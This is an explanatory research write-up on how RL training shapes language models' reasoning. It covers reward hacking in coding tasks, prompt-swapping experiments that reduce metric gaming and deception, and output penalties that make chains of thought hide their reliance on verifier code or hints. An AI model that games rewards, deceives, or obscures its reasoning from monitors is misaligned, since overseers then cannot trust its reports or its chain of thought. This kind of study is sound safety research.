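One commenter suggested how training could increase hacking even though every example ended honestly. In this account, the model has firmer habits about what kind of program to write than about what to think beforehand, so the same training changes its thoughts more. The model also tends to make its answers agree with its reasoning, so hackier thoughts lead to more hacks. The commenter saw support for this in the models that started out hacking a lot and improved.

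The 1 − *p* rule makes the suggestion more precise. If the model already writes honest code 95% of the time, training has little room to strengthen that behavior, but it has plenty of room to strengthen a thought the model has 10% of the time. Whether the hack rate on the plain prompt rises or falls then depends on which changes faster, how often the model has the thought or how often it hacks after having it. With the assumed numbers, the hack rate starts at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If the model comes to have the thought 30% of the time and still hacks after 40% of such thoughts, the rate goes up to 15.5%.

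But in the data, honest code follows every such thought. A model that reproduced the data exactly would state the intention to hack 32% of the time and never hack. Another commenter therefore expected longer training to reduce hacking, perhaps below its starting rate. The experiment used few examples, and the model may have learned to produce the thoughts but not yet to follow them with honest code.

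Other readers thought the data selection might matter. On problems where hacking is difficult, considering a hack and dropping it may be the closest a model comes to hacking, so a filter that keeps mainly those problems would favour such behaviour. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this risk, because even a problem that invites hacking usually yields an honest response. The more important missing control is fine-tuning on the programs without the thoughts, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. Until someone runs that experiment, the thoughts are the most plausible cause of the effect but not a proven one.

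Turner, who supervised the work, regards it as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter objected that this view combines a claim about written reasoning with a claim about internal computation. The experiment tests only the first claim. When a response gets a positive multiplier, the update makes its written reasoning more likely. But it doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal computation that produced the text, because a different change to the weights may be an easier way to make the same words likely.

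### Reversing the swap

Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure. They generated responses with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour and trained on them with a prompt that allowed or encouraged it. In one test, they picked the best of 50 responses from GPT-4.1-mini, as scored on an easily gamed metric, and fine-tuned the model on them. Gaming increased when the generation and training prompts were the same, whether neutral, encouraging or discouraging, but decreased when the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt.

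This is what we would expect from *f* − *p*. Selecting by a flawed metric makes gaming more common in the data than in the model's own responses to the same prompt. A permissive prompt raises *p*, and if *p* rises above *f*, the push becomes negative.

They also tried the method with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B wrote emails, and a reward model that had learned from an imperfect lie detector favoured lies the detector had missed. Training with the more permissive prompt reduced deception compared with standard training. When the detector caught 95% of lies instead of 70%, the advantage disappeared, and the model deceived in 6.0% of responses, compared with 4.4% under standard training. Azarbal and colleagues later found that GRPO's clipping had contributed to the benefit in this setting by restraining the updates, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the change of prompts.

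### A penalty on the output reaches the thoughts

A developer may want to train the final output to look a certain way without changing the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that this is difficult, even if the grader never sees the thoughts. The researchers call this effect on the thoughts feedback spillover.

Write *c* for the chain of thought and *o* for the output. The reward has two parts, *R*ₜₐₛₖ for solving the task and *R*ₒᵤₜ for how the output looks, which is negative if the output contains something unwanted. REINFORCE multiplies the sum of the rewards by the gradients of both parts of the text:

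$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{out}}\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid c)\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, *R*ₒᵤₜ times the gradient for the thoughts, punishes thoughts for what the output looks like. The effect does not average out, because the output depends on the thoughts. For example, a model that has just written about the tests in its thoughts is more likely to mention them in its output.

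Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from the reward if the final answer mentions the tests. The model mentions them 60% of the time after the sentence about empty input and 20% of the time otherwise. The penalty then gives the sentence an average push of 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.064. The sentence's effect on the pass rate still contributes +0.016, but the total is −0.048, so the model stops writing a useful sentence. Credit assignment is working correctly here, because the sentence does make the penalty more likely and broadcast credit reflects that on average.

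The researchers call this route conditional spillover. The other route, parametric spillover, goes through shared weights. The update that makes the word "tests" less likely in the output also changes the weights that produce the word in the thoughts, and would do so even if the thoughts had no influence on the output.

### Three tasks with an output penalty

The paper tests spillover in three settings and reports averages over ten runs for each:

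- **Puzzles with a script.** Qwen3-8B submits its answer to a puzzle by calling a program that checks it. The researchers changed the correct answers at random, so the model can succeed reliably only by reading the answer in the program's code. The penalty applies if the output contains the word "verifier" or, in another version, if a language model judges that the output talks about reading the code.
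- **Derivatives.** A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applies if the output contains the derivative written out in full. The prompt shows a method that avoids this, but the untrained model doesn't use it.
- **Questions with a hint.** Qwen3-4B answers questions whose correct answers are random, with a hint in the prompt that gives the answer away. The penalty applies if the output mentions the hint.

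In all three, the penalized feature became rarer in the thoughts as well, and in the puzzles and the questions the model still got its answers from the code or the hint. A reader pointed out that the derivative task is different because the unwanted behaviour there is writing the expanded form, so a model that stops writing it has not concealed anything. The researchers agreed, and describe this case as a large change in how the model reasons. It is just as informative about credit, because a penalty on one part of the response changed another.

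An earlier note by the same team, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025), gives some evidence that both routes matter. The model had to work out which objects set off a detector, and was penalized if its output contained the word "detector". The word could then disappear entirely from its thoughts as well. When one model wrote the thoughts and another wrote the output, the word disappeared from the thoughts only some of the time. Because the two models don't share weights, the researchers took the cases where it still disappeared as a sign of the conditional route.

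### Giving each reward to the tokens it concerns

Using two models removes the parametric route. For the conditional one, the researchers propose reward targeting, which deletes the unwanted term from the update:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c)+\big(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{out}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid c)$$

The thoughts now get credit only for solving the task. In the example, the sentence about empty input gets its +0.016 back, and training discourages mentioning the tests only in the output tokens.

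With reward targeting, the update is no longer the gradient of the expected total reward. Following that gradient would teach the model to avoid the penalty partly by changing its thoughts, and reward targeting deliberately gives up that part of the improvement. It also needs the two rewards separately, so it doesn't work if the trainer adds them up before computing one advantage per response, as GRPO does in its simplest form.

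The two remedies together removed the spillover completely in the puzzle setting, with a high training reward. In the derivative setting, they restored most of the written-out derivatives at the same reward. In the hint setting, every remedy lowered the reward, and with both it fell close to zero, although the thoughts mentioned the hint about as often as without the penalty. Perhaps the model can't easily avoid mentioning the hint in its output when its thoughts are full of references to it, so it either incurs the penalty or fails the task.

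Even without a remedy, a thought can survive the penalty if it earns enough credit for solving the task. With the numbers above, the break-even point is a 40-point increase in the pass rate. A sentence that raises the rate by 10 points disappears, whereas one that raises it by 50 points gets +0.080 − 0.064 = +0.016 and keeps becoming more likely. This agrees with earlier studies, in which reasoning that the model needed for the task stayed in the chain of thought under such pressure. In the puzzle and hint settings, the model could use the answer without writing where it came from, so its remarks about the source earned little credit to offset the penalty.
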